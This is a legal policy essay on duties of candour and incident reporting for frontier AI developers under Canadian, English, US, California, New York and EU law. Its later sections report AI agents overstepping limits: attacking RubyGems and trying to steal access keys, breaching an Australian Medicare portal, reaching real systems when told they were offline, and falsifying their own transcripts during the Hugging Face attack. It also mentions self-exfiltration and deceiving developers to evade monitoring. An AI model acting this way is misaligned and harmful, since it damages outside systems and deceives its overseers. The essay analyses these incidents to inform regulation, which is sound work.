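Six years later the Court had to decide how much the duty allowed a party to leave unsaid. In the spring of 2013, a group of Ottawa condominium corporations decided to end their winter maintenance contract with a company called Callow, which the contract let them do for any reason on ten days' notice. They did not tell Callow until September. Over the summer, Callow did free extra work in the hope of earning a renewal, and the condominiums' representatives encouraged it to think that one was likely.

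In *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), the Court held that the condominiums had used their contractual right dishonestly. Justice Kasirer, writing for the majority, drew on Quebec's rule against abusing a contractual right, treating it as a guide rather than as binding law in Ontario. He held that a party can sometimes knowingly mislead through half-truths, omissions and even silence, so the condominiums should have corrected the false impression they had helped to create. Three judges agreed with the result but objected to the use of Quebec law, which they considered unnecessary and likely to confuse common-law lawyers. Justice Côté dissented because she thought the condominiums' silence was permissible and did not amount to active dishonesty.

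Under *Callow*, a developer that reassured a Toronto hospital about a model's safety and later found a serious flaw would take a considerable risk by saying nothing while the hospital expanded its use of the model. The hospital would have a much weaker claim if the developer had never said anything about safety.

English law has moved less toward recognizing good faith. In *Yam Seng v ITC* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt suggested that English hostility to good faith was at odds with the approach in much of the world. He implied a duty of honesty into an agreement to distribute Manchester United toiletries, and reasoned that long-term contracts that depend on trust and communication may require more than honesty. The Court of Appeal has since warned against building a general principle from such cases.

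In a later, bolder ruling, *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found a duty of good faith in the contracts of sub-postmasters whom the Post Office had blamed for shortfalls in its Horizon accounting system. The terms it implied included a duty not to conceal known bugs that could affect the sub-postmasters' accounts. That is close to what candour would require of an AI supplier, but it still depended on a contract.

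### Does a borrowed clause keep its meaning?

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, predicted such results in *Legal Irritants* (1998), after an EU directive had introduced good faith into British consumer law. He argued that a good-faith clause would irritate the law around it and cause changes that nobody had planned, rather than being simply accepted or rejected, as lawyers often suggest when they call a borrowed rule a transplant. German good faith had developed among firms that cooperated through industry associations, and among judges and professors who built general doctrines out of individual cases. British markets were more arm's-length, and British judges kept closer to the facts of each case, so he expected the same words to produce different law.

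These cases mostly support Teubner. Quebec's law includes the broad duty to inform applied in *Bail*, but the Supreme Court of Canada brought into the common law only a ban on knowingly misleading the other party to a contract. English judges turned good faith into a question about what a particular contract implies, while Delaware judges reduced it to a way of filling gaps in contracts. Teubner's economic explanation is less convincing. Businesses in Quebec and Ontario trade in much the same economy and under the same final court of appeal, yet their duties to disclose differ, which suggests that legal tradition matters more than his account of markets implies.

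Good faith can still be useful when its meaning changes, as *Callow* showed by giving a small contractor a remedy it might not otherwise have had. The ban on creating or maintaining a false impression carries over best, while the duty to volunteer facts when nobody has been misled carries over worst, even though that duty is the most useful part for AI safety. An American legislature that wanted the duty would have to write it into the statute explicitly rather than rely on courts to infer it from the words "good faith".

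### Compelled speech

A statute of that kind would then have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from laws that force them to speak as well as from censorship. American law still contains thousands of disclosure rules, from food labels to company accounts. Under the lenient test the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer* (1985), a law may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. Laws that compel opinions on contested subjects usually face much stricter review.

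Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show where that boundary may lie. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered provisions of a law that required large social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that the provisions were probably unconstitutional because they compelled companies to take positions on political controversies, and California later agreed not to enforce them. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the state on request. The court held that this requirement was also probably unconstitutional, and that the First Amendment applied even to reports sent only to the government.

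However, the *NetChoice* judges said that requiring businesses to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. They objected to making companies judge lawful speech. A report on whether a model can break into a power company's network is much closer to a product-safety test than to an opinion about hate speech.

The facts may still be controversial. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators disagreed with a UN agency's view that it was probably carcinogenic. Developers could make the same argument about a required statement that a model "poses a catastrophic risk", since experts disagree about how to measure such risk. It would be harder for them to object to a duty to report that the model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks. The D.C. Circuit also struck down a rule making manufacturers state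 that their products had not been found free of minerals financing war in Congo. The judges thought the label forced companies to accept moral blame. As in *Orkem*, it is safer to require developers to report facts than to admit fault.

A more recent case concerns a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is preliminary and concerns relatively dry information, so it gives only modest support to a law requiring developers to be candid about danger.

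An open-ended duty would probably fare worse in court than any of these statutes, because American courts are stricter about vagueness when a law regulates speech. A duty to report test results, incidents and known safeguard failures confidentially to a regulator would be easier to defend. It could include a catch-all for other material facts about the same risks, but that part would be the most vulnerable to challenge.

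### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

In a prominent recent American dispute over an AI company's good intentions, the government was the company's customer. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its model Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not safe for those uses and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In late February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, he designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes, which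 led to two lawsuits.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The department had granted the company Top Secret clearance while the restrictions were in place, and no longer argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. She held that this was unlawful retaliation for speech, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a risk.

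In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second and broader statute, a 2018 law on procurement security. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that only its conduct mattered under the definition. Anthropic denied having a remote off switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the judges took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model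 could shut down during a military operation.

The majority also disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted. It accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) had suggested a different claim, that the government was in effect compelling Anthropic to create new models that would do what the company objected to. If courts accepted that building a model is a form of speech, developers might try to extend the argument to safety rules, although a duty to report test results would not require them to change a model.

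Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" refers to deliberate subversion by deceptive means because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She distinguished this from "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority blurred the difference between hostile acts and openly stated licensing terms. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

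On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition, but its spokesman had earlier said that the ruling completely validated the department's position. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, and noted that the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

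The case is an imperfect guide to safety regulation because the department was buying a product and wanted fewer restrictions, whereas a safety regulator would more often want additional ones. Still, the ruling shows how little good faith may count under an American statute that does not mention it. A German judge applying a general clause could consider whether a company had been open about its terms, but the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that neither openness nor honest motives excluded Anthropic from the definition.

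The department's reasons could also discourage candour. One was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. An under secretary wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, while Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Developers now have reason to fear that raising an awkward subject with officials will count as evidence against them. An American duty of candour would probably need to limit how the government could use information that companies volunteered.

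## What would candid disclosure of dangerous capabilities require?

A statute requiring developers to be candid about dangerous capabilities would need to specify what a company must disclose, how soon, to whom, and when it must correct earlier statements. Without these details, the statute would be hard to obey and even harder to check. California's SB 53 specifies some of them for released models, but it requires much less for models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

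### What to include

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should report about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models. The questions cover the model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and its internal governance. Developers would answer some with a number, such as the share of changes to their training process that a human expert reviews, and others with a description, such as how they have tried to get the model past their own monitors.

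Charnock and colleagues expect companies to object to some of this, so they pick four questions that they think bring large benefits with little burden. One is how far the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as hacking. This one matters most for candour, because a company that answers it honestly must disclose a sudden jump in ability even if no regulator suspected one. The other three cover the safeguards in place, the human review of training changes, and the worrying behaviours the company watches for.

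The list is less specific about how complete an answer must be. German courts already hold that accurate figures can mislead if the speaker leaves out what they mean. By that standard, a developer reporting that its model completed 3 of 20 hacking tasks should also say whether the testers had removed the safeguards, how hard they tried to bring out the ability, and what they didn't test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a regulator who isn't told this may take it for an upper bound.

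A duty to disclose bad results could also discourage companies from looking for them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk for public disclosures about internal governance, and it applies equally to capability tests. Presuming that a developer knows what it should have tested for, on the model of *Bail*, would reduce that temptation. This presumption would work reasonably well for hacking, where many tests exist, but less well for a model's ability to deceive its developers, because experts still disagree about how to measure it.

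### How soon to disclose, and when to correct

Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. Reports triggered by changes are more informative, but the company has to notice the change and admit that it is significant. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues, under which a developer would report whenever something invalidated its safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe enough to use. A large jump in ability would call for a full report, but a short confirmation might be enough for a quarter in which little had changed.

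For dangerous capabilities, a more precise trigger would be the point at which a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed one of its own thresholds. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed in that situation, even without direct evidence. It did so publicly in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, so it paused work on the model, moved it to isolated testing and committed to an outside evaluation. Companies can evidently disclose a suspicion before they have proof. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and a company under less scrutiny might be less forthcoming.

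An official could check this trigger against test logs and the minutes of safety meetings. Its main weakness is that the company writes the thresholds and could set them too high, so a regulator would also need the power to object to them.

The duty to correct could follow the reasoning in *Callow*, where the condominium corporations should have corrected a false impression they had helped create. If a developer had called a model's hacking ability modest and new tests contradicted that, it would have to correct the statement as quickly as it would report a new finding. Otherwise, a developer could disclose early, while the results were reassuring, and then say nothing more.

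### What to tell the regulator and what to publish

A regulator needs more detail than the public and can keep it confidential. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a high-level report and send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. Some information could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. They also note that developers can usually describe their methods for shaping a model's behaviour safely, but that an attacker could study the safeguards that catch violations to evade them.

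A similar distinction applies between disclosing that a model has a dangerous capability and disclosing how to use it. If hospitals and power companies know that a new model can break into well-defended networks, they can fix their systems sooner, and they don't need the prompts that produced the attack. If the model found an unknown flaw in someone's software, the developer should tell the software's maker first and leave time for a repair. The expert group that advised California on frontier AI similarly recommended that companies could publish general risks but should handle specific vulnerabilities carefully.

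Even a general announcement may help a thief identify which company's model is worth stealing, or prompt a competitor to speed up its own work. Those risks are good reasons to let a company delay publication briefly while it secures the model, provided the regulator already knows.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because publication destroys a secret permanently. According to LawAI, xAI argued in its challenge to California's law on training data that forced publication takes its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. A confidential filing is much less vulnerable to that argument, since the information stays secret. Companies also seldom need to keep a model's abilities secret for long, since most developers advertise them on the day of release.

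### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

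California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 contains most of the disclosure rules. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use. The developer largely chooses what to promise in the framework, but must then comply with it. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

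When the company deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Lending it to an outside tester does not count, and neither does giving it to every employee.

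The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public-records law. The statute doesn't say how detailed a summary must be. There is also nothing to summarize unless the company has made an assessment, and its framework affects whether it does. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but obeyed its supervisors might fall outside it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework could still apply, but the company has designated the newer document as its framework under SB 53.

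A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This compromise is sensible because readers learn that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company had a good reason to remove it. But a company does not need to redact a result it never put in its summary, and the statute does not require it to list what the summary leaves out.

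According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued in August 2026 that California's rules should do more than require reporting.

### "Made in good faith"

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements "made in good faith" if they were also reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

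The exception combines the two meanings of good faith, so honest belief is not enough. It should protect a developer that competently tests a model and reports that the model cannot help design a pathogen, even if an outside researcher gets the model to do so a month later. It would probably not protect a company whose testers had warned that the tests were too weak to support that claim, even if the chief executive sincerely believed the claim was true.

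The first drafts had no such exception. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a flat ban on materially false or misleading statements. The bill would then also have required companies to publish their assessments of internal risk. The bill's author had agreed to an amendment that would have made it a critical safety incident when a model first reached one of its developer's danger thresholds. The developer would have had 15 days to report the incident to the Attorney General, even if no one had been harmed.

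That amendment was the closest California came to requiring candid disclosure of dangerous capabilities, but the bill had changed by 5 September. The threshold was gone from the definition of an incident, the internal assessments had become confidential summaries, and the good-faith exception was in the text. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from 11 September, lists the last two among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Business groups still objected that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error risked punishing "good-faith developers", meaning honest ones that had made a mistake.

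In SB 53, good faith excuses some statements that turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't require a developer to make any statements. A company that discovers a dangerous capability and tells no one doesn't need the good-faith exception, because it has made no statement that could be false.

### Does the ban reward silence?

A cautious lawyer might conclude that saying as little as possible is safest under SB 53. The Attorney General could call each added statement about a model's risks misleading, while an omission seldom causes trouble. American securities law has a similar gap. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors could not use the main rule against misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, though they could sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

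The usual reply is that SB 53 does not allow complete silence. A large developer must publish a framework and a transparency report and submit its summaries, and the ban on misleading statements applies to these documents. A report that described five reassuring tests but omitted a sixth, alarming one would be a half-truth. The good-faith exception also makes it safer to volunteer more, since a developer that shares a preliminary finding with suitable warnings is unlikely to be penalized if the finding proves wrong.

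That reply is convincing for released models but much weaker for internal ones, where the company submits a summary only four times a year and decides how much to put in it. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use against them. But a record of vague statements is hard to use against anyone. The ban would do more good if every summary also had to contain a short list of facts, such as the worst result in each risk category, because a company would then have to either disclose the result or lie about it.

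### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. As Charnock and colleagues note, the act requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers must file confidential summaries of that risk every quarter. Like California, New York does not specify what developers should disclose about their internal models. But it places a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of examining banks and insurers and might be better at noticing an evasive summary.

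Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must disclose more detail, but mostly around the time of release. A signatory must give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time it places the model on the EU market. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version immediately. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, so the AI Office does learn about earlier internal use, though the company may have relied on the model for months by then.

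The Code handles corrections better than SB 53. OpenAI's framework says that, for models subject to the AI Act, the company will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. For instance, further training might have changed the model's abilities. The company also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip that update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could leave an outdated report in place if the release is delayed.

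The AI Act itself has one earlier duty, which requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 operations. From this notice, the Commission learns that a large model exists, but not necessarily that it is dangerous. According to the Act's preamble, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers an unreleased model that engineers use to write the code for a commercial service.

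### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public dispute over whether a company had kept its promises under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

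OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified this earlier. It also doubted that the company could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on approximations.

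OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its interpretation openly on the day of release. Its position would be stronger if it had amended the framework first, because a company that writes an ambiguous promise should not be free to choose the meaning that suits it once the promise becomes inconvenient. Civil-law courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the party that drafted them. A California court might be more lenient, especially if it found OpenAI's reading honest and reasonable.

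*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes at least three further violations alleged in September by the Midas Project, a watchdog. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and treats harmful manipulation as a fourth, less developed category. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It was most concerned about loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category.

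OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It pointed to its published system cards and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer framework explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. In it, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model.

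But the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and SB 53 requires a published summary of such assessments and their results. Readers should therefore be able to find a summary of OpenAI's assessment, unless it never made one, in which case it needs to explain how it followed its framework. The September complaint is therefore stronger than the February one, at least on loss of control.

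Neither complaint had led to a public finding by early December 2026. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Its later actions have centred on the Hugging Face attack. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, but the title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

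### A dangerous result on a Monday

Suppose a large San Francisco developer has let 800 engineers use an unreleased model for six weeks. Its testers now report that the model, with its safeguards removed, took over a simulated power company's network in 6 of 20 attempts, which the company's best public model had never done. Managers can no longer rule out that the new model has crossed the highest cyber threshold in their framework. Three weeks ago, the company told the Office of Emergency Services in its quarterly summary that internal use posed little cyber risk.

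SB 53 requires little of the company that week. The company has not deployed the model, so it owes no transparency report. The test harmed nobody and the model did not deceive its developer, so there is no critical safety incident to report. The next summary is due in about ten weeks. The statute mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but the phrase may refer only to changes in the reporting schedule. The old summary was honest and reasonable when the company wrote it, and no provision expressly requires a correction.

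The company does have to follow its own framework, so if it promised to restrict internal access at this threshold, it must do so now. It also cannot tell a journalist on Wednesday that its internal models are no better at hacking than its public ones. Under the abandoned July amendment, it would have had 15 days to report that the model had reached the threshold, although it might have argued that being unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold was different from finding that it had.

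| Source of the duty | That week | Later |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow the published framework; make no misleading statements | Confidential summary in about ten weeks; transparency report at release |
| RAISE Act, once in force | Probably no report of the test result | Confidential quarterly summary |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Notify the Commission of the model's size if the two-week deadline falls then; answer any formal request | Full report to the AI Office around the time of EU release |
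| Objective good-faith duty, if a legislature adopted one | Tell the regulator about the result, correct the old summary, and check whether released models have the same ability | Regular updates; a public account once it is safe to give one |

Official guidance on a good-faith duty might allow three days for the initial notice. By Thursday, the company would send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential page or two giving the 6 successes in 20 attempts, the test conditions, the number of employees with access and the restrictions it had imposed. It would say what it did not yet know, such as whether the model could do the same against a real network with active defenders. It would also withdraw the reassuring sentence in its last summary. If it sold other models in Europe, it should send the AI Office the same notice.

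The testers would spend the rest of the week running the same tests on the company's public models, in case a new testing method had revealed an ability those models already had. If a public model succeeded, the company would have to warn customers who had given that model control of their networks, much as Hydro-Québec should have passed on the soil report.

The company could delay the public announcement until it had secured the model, but probably not until release, because power companies would need time to prepare. It could leave the prompts and the details of the attack out of its notice unless the regulator needed them to repeat the test.

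## What would cooperative incident reporting require?

Incident reporting begins after a model has done something it should not have, often to someone else's computers. A cooperative developer would promptly tell the regulator and the people affected, update its account as it learned more, and report near misses too. EU and California laws both require some incident reports. But in 2026 AI agents got into a series of outside systems during training and testing, and the developers could reasonably argue that neither law required them to report most of these events.

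### The 2026 incidents

RubyGems is a public library of code packages for the programming language Ruby. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) report that AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to the library on 11 and 12 May and tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems stopped registering new users for four days. The attack's purpose puzzled security companies because the agents were collecting public documents from British local councils. The researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI in September, partly because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names.

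OpenAI replied that the tasks it had given the agents were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why RubyGems had to learn from outsiders, four months later, whose agents they were. It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the findings on his blog, thought that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its logs or known about it and decided not to contact RubyGems. Deliberate silence would be the more serious failing, but an objective standard could also cover a failure to look, because a fair-minded company that discovers its agents attacking one outside system will search its records for other attacks.

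OpenAI did run such a search after the Hugging Face attack and found a breach in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails released in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

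The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff first looked at it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay.

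Agents from OpenAI also wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The company treated this as misalignment (models behaving in ways it did not intend) rather than as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

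OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much faster, and it reported that one to the AI Office as well as the public. Anthropic also published its own cases. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises after being told they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious package that 15 computers installed. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, and the Indian Express put the number at three. It is less clear when Anthropic and Google first knew about their incidents, or when they warned the affected organisations.

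| Incident | When the developer knew | Whom it told, and when | Did the law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, 11–12 May | Unclear | Neither RubyGems nor the AI Office before researchers published on 11 September | Arguable in the EU; probably not in California |
| German wiki, from about May | Weeks before it confirmed the case, according to Reuters | The public, in early September | Probably not |
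| Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, on 10 September; OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office | Arguable in the EU; probably not in California; Australia had no dedicated AI safety law |
| Hugging Face, July | Staff noticed suspicious agent activity on 27 June, before the break-in | The public, by 22 July; also the AI Office | Arguably yes in the EU; uncertain in California |
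| Anthropic's four incidents | Unclear | The public, in stages from 30 July to 9 September | Arguable in the EU; probably not in California |
| Google's break-ins | Unclear | The public, in September | Arguable in the EU; probably not in California |

### A definition written for something else

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

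- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that legislators wrote the Act's definition of "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, so the attack on it could plausibly qualify only as harm to property. But the Act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects. On that reading, a model could steal a software company's entire source code without causing a serious incident.

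The European Commission has tried to stretch the definition. In its guidelines, it counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Code of Practice uses similar wording. It gives signatories five days to report such a breach after they learn that their model was involved, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

Theft of a model's weights clearly fits the Commission's wording. LawAI argues that a model's attack on someone else also fits. The guidelines already treat the model as a possible attacker, since one of their examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. The Code also lists hacking by models among the risks that signatories must manage.

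This reading is sensible, because the AI Office has at least as much reason to hear about attacks by a model as about attacks on one. But it would be a weaker basis for a fine, because neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company could object that the Commission was punishing it under a definition the legislature did not write.

A further problem is that the Act's duties clearly apply only to models on the EU market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it did not intend to release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI reasons that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better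 argument for reporting nothing.

LawAI wants the AI Office to settle these questions in new guidelines. It says the guidelines should confirm that the duty covers attacks by models and extend it to near misses that reveal a materially higher risk. LawAI also wants developers to report incidents involving models used only internally if those incidents have a foreseeable and substantial effect in the EU, though it concedes that the Act may not support this.

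### California waits for an injury

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. These deadlines are reasonable, but few events trigger them.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require physical harm or a catastrophe. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is very high. A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without the developer having to tell the state, as long as no one was killed or injured as a result.

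The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, so OpenAI might have had to report that incident on this ground. LawAI considers the risk threshold too subjective for a developer to apply with confidence. A company that wants to avoid reporting can usually find an expert who doubts that the risk has materially increased.

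Even when SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident, the report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Later corrections are optional, and the law does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand an investigation or a follow-up report. The office also cannot pass the report to other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

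Executive Order N-9-26 told California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the present definition stands unless the legislature changes it. LawAI has proposed detailed amendments. Its top priority is to make developers report certain observable events whether or not anyone is harmed, namely:

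- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their theft;
- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or its disruption.

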